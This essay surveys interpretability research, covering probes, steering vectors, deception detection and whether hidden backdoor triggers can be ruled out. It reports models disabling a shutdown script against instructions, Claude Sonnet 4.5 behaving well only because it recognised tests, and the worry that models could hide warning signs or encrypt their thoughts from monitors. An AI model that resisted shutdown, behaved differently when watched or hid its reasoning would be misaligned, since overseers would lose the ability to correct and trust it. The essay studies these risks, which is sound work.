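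*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also lists obstacles to full reverse-engineering, including persistent reconstruction error, later parts of a model compensating for ablated ones, and the growing use of models that work through many steps with outside tools. The team wants such ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, but would judge it by results on practical tasks.

Critics reply that the practical results may not last. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that metrics will crowd out understanding. In the discussion of Gao's post, one commenter argued that optimising against a warning sign found inside a model encourages the model to hide the sign, whereas a fuller understanding might let developers correct the cause. Another commenter added that a model could in the worst case encrypt its thoughts, leaving nothing to monitor. The DeepMind team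 partly agrees with the critics, warning that a proxy task loses its value when researchers optimise for it too hard.

The ambitious and pragmatic programmes are closer than their names suggest. The reader who doubted that complete understanding is possible also considered the weaker aim of making people's answers about a model much more reliable, though not certain, and saw little reason to call this aim ambitious rather than pragmatic. Whether an incomplete description is enough depends on the task.

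### Predicting an output

Predicting what a model will do in one kind of situation may not require any description of its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports an experiment in which models solved math problems one at a time in a terminal. The researchers told each model that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem, before it had finished them all. Models sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was in the terminal, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

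The researchers read the written reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. If so, telling it that shutdown took absolute priority should change its behaviour. When they did, Gemini always complied. Their summary fits in a sentence and covers one domain. Its precision is low, since it predicts whether the model will disable the script but not which words it will write.

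A domain summary is enough for this purpose if the next case belongs to the same domain and the user can tell. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the research organisation Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team suspects that these models treat the script as a coding puzzle, but can't examine them to find out.

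### Editing one behaviour

To edit a behaviour from inside a model, researchers have to find something that controls it and know what else the edit will change. A 2025 case shows how little of the network they may need to describe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero on Anthropic's usual safety tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

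Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that they could add or subtract while the model ran. In general, researchers can obtain one by comparing the activations on two contrasting prompts:

v = a(prompt suggesting a test) − a(prompt suggesting ordinary use)

a′ = a − αv

Here a is the list of activations at some layer, a′ is the edited list, and α sets the strength of the edit. The team's best vector came from a single pair of prompts. With the edit, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Researchers have worked on sparse autoencoders for years, but features from them did no better.

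The edit needed only one direction, and the researchers understood very little of the computation around it. But the DeepMind team notes that it is hard to show that the change in behaviour came from reduced awareness of testing and not from a side effect. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, yet did not bring out the misbehaviour. A researcher who measured only what the model said about tests would have counted all of these vectors as equally successful.

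A summary of one domain can therefore be enough to make an edit but not to show that the edit is safe in other domains. Vigouroux and Sharkey met this problem when they removed weights chosen using two prompts and disrupted unrelated text. Running the edited model on many other inputs can reveal side effects without a description of how the model handles those inputs. This gives a good estimate of common side effects but can miss rare ones.

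Researchers sometimes need to edit a model's internals because they can't obtain better data. In one project the DeepMind team supervised, every training example contained the same misleading cue, so the data alone could not teach the model to ignore it. The researchers identified the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts and removed them during training. This required them to recognise those concepts, but not to know everything else the model was learning.

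### Detecting a known kind of deception

A deception detector has to work wherever deception might occur, but it needs only one reliable signal in each place. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that computes w · a + b from the activations a and raises an alarm when the result is above a threshold. For a layer with 4,096 activations, w and b together contain 4,097 numbers. Someone can use the probe without knowing how the model produces or uses the signal.

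How precise a probe for deception must be depends on how rare deception is. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 90 per cent of the deceptive answers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. In a million answers, it catches 90 of the 100 deceptive answers but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers is deceptive. If it wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of honest answers, nearly half of the flagged answers are deceptive.

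The probe must also respond to deception itself, not to something that accompanies it in the examples. For instance, a probe that detects false sentences might raise an alarm when a model is only quoting a character in a novel. Hu and colleagues stress that researchers can often read a variable from activations even though the model doesn't use it. The DeepMind team warns that a detector that only recognises a model thinking "I should lie now" would do perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception without an explicit admission. Williams and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether present models have the mental states that lying requires. Until researchers agree on an answer, they may disagree about which examples to label as lies.

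A domain summary is enough if future deception resembles the deception in the examples. The DeepMind team thinks it reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until researchers find better natural examples, because success on artificial examples may not carry over to natural ones.

### Ruling out an unknown kind

Showing that a model has no hidden form of deception is much harder, because nobody knows which signal to look for. Ordinary tests give only a statistical answer. If a million randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that failures occur on fewer than three inputs in a million. But if a model behaves badly only after one particular sequence of four tokens, random tests would almost certainly miss it, because a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token sequences.

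A global description is not always better than a local one, because it can miss a rare behaviour triggered by a few tokens. Specifying a four-token trigger takes about 62 bits, whereas the weights of the 67-million-weight language model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues take up about two billion. A description could account for nearly every bit of such a model, and predict its average behaviour almost perfectly, yet still leave out the trigger. To rule out a rare behaviour, the description has to cover every part of the network that could produce it and every input the network could receive, with a limit on its worst-case error. The proofs by Gross and colleagues covered every input, but their networks only found the largest of four numbers, and nothing comparable exists for a language model.

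Finding an unknown problem is easier than showing that there is none. The DeepMind team describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped with this kind of search. A local discovery can show that a model has a hidden goal, but if the search fails, the model might still have one.

Nanda no longer expects interpretability to provide robust guarantees. The summary of Wiblin's July 2025 interview with him suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still be useful alongside other techniques. If a detector recognises a concept nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses the concept three times in a row is one in 1,000. But watching the model for longer doesn't help with the 10 per cent of concepts that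 the detector never recognises, and an unfamiliar kind of deception may well depend on such concepts.

### Human and machine readers

People can't read a complete account of a large model if it is anywhere near as long as the weights. If the weights fill 10 terabytes, a description of the same length, at one byte per character, would fill about ten million novels of a million characters each. Even if the description could be 100 times shorter because it relied on concepts the reader already had, a person reading a novel a day would need more than 270 years to finish it. At four characters per token, the shorter description would have about 25 billion tokens. A thousand copies of a language model, each reading 1,000 tokens a second, could read it in about seven hours.

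*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, proposes training AI assistants to interpret models. Its example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, in which an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts and a decoder answers questions about the model using only that list. Developers first train the pair to predict the model's output from its activations on large amounts of web text, then train the decoder to answer people's questions. The list is short so that people can inspect what each answer is based on, and it doesn't have to be the model's one true set of features.

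The proposal combines a global account with local ones. The assistant stores what it has learned about the whole model in its own weights, in a form that nobody can read, and gives a person a short answer to one question. If the account had to be self-contained, its length would include the assistant's weights, just as the whole-package theorem counts any other decoder. But length matters much less when a machine reads the account.

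People still have to check the answers, because Yogesh warns that machine-written explanations can be hallucinated. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* therefore suggests rewarding assistants for making testable claims and for helping people answer questions correctly. It adds that another language model could replace the people during training, which would be cheaper but might favour explanations that help only language models. A predicted output or an edit is easy to check by running the model, but no such experiment can confirm a claim that the model has no hidden deception. The assistant may also have learned nothing about a trigger that never appeared in its training data.

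A formal proof could settle a claim of this kind without anyone understanding the whole argument. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) introduces Jason Gross, the lead author of the work on compact proofs, as a member of the team that verified the encryption code used in HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites. Gross also helps develop Coq, a program that checks proofs. Someone who trusts the checker can accept a proof too long to read, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but they need to understand the statement it proves. People can specify precisely what encryption code should compute, but nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for a language model not to deceive. If an AI assistant wrote one, people would still have to check it.
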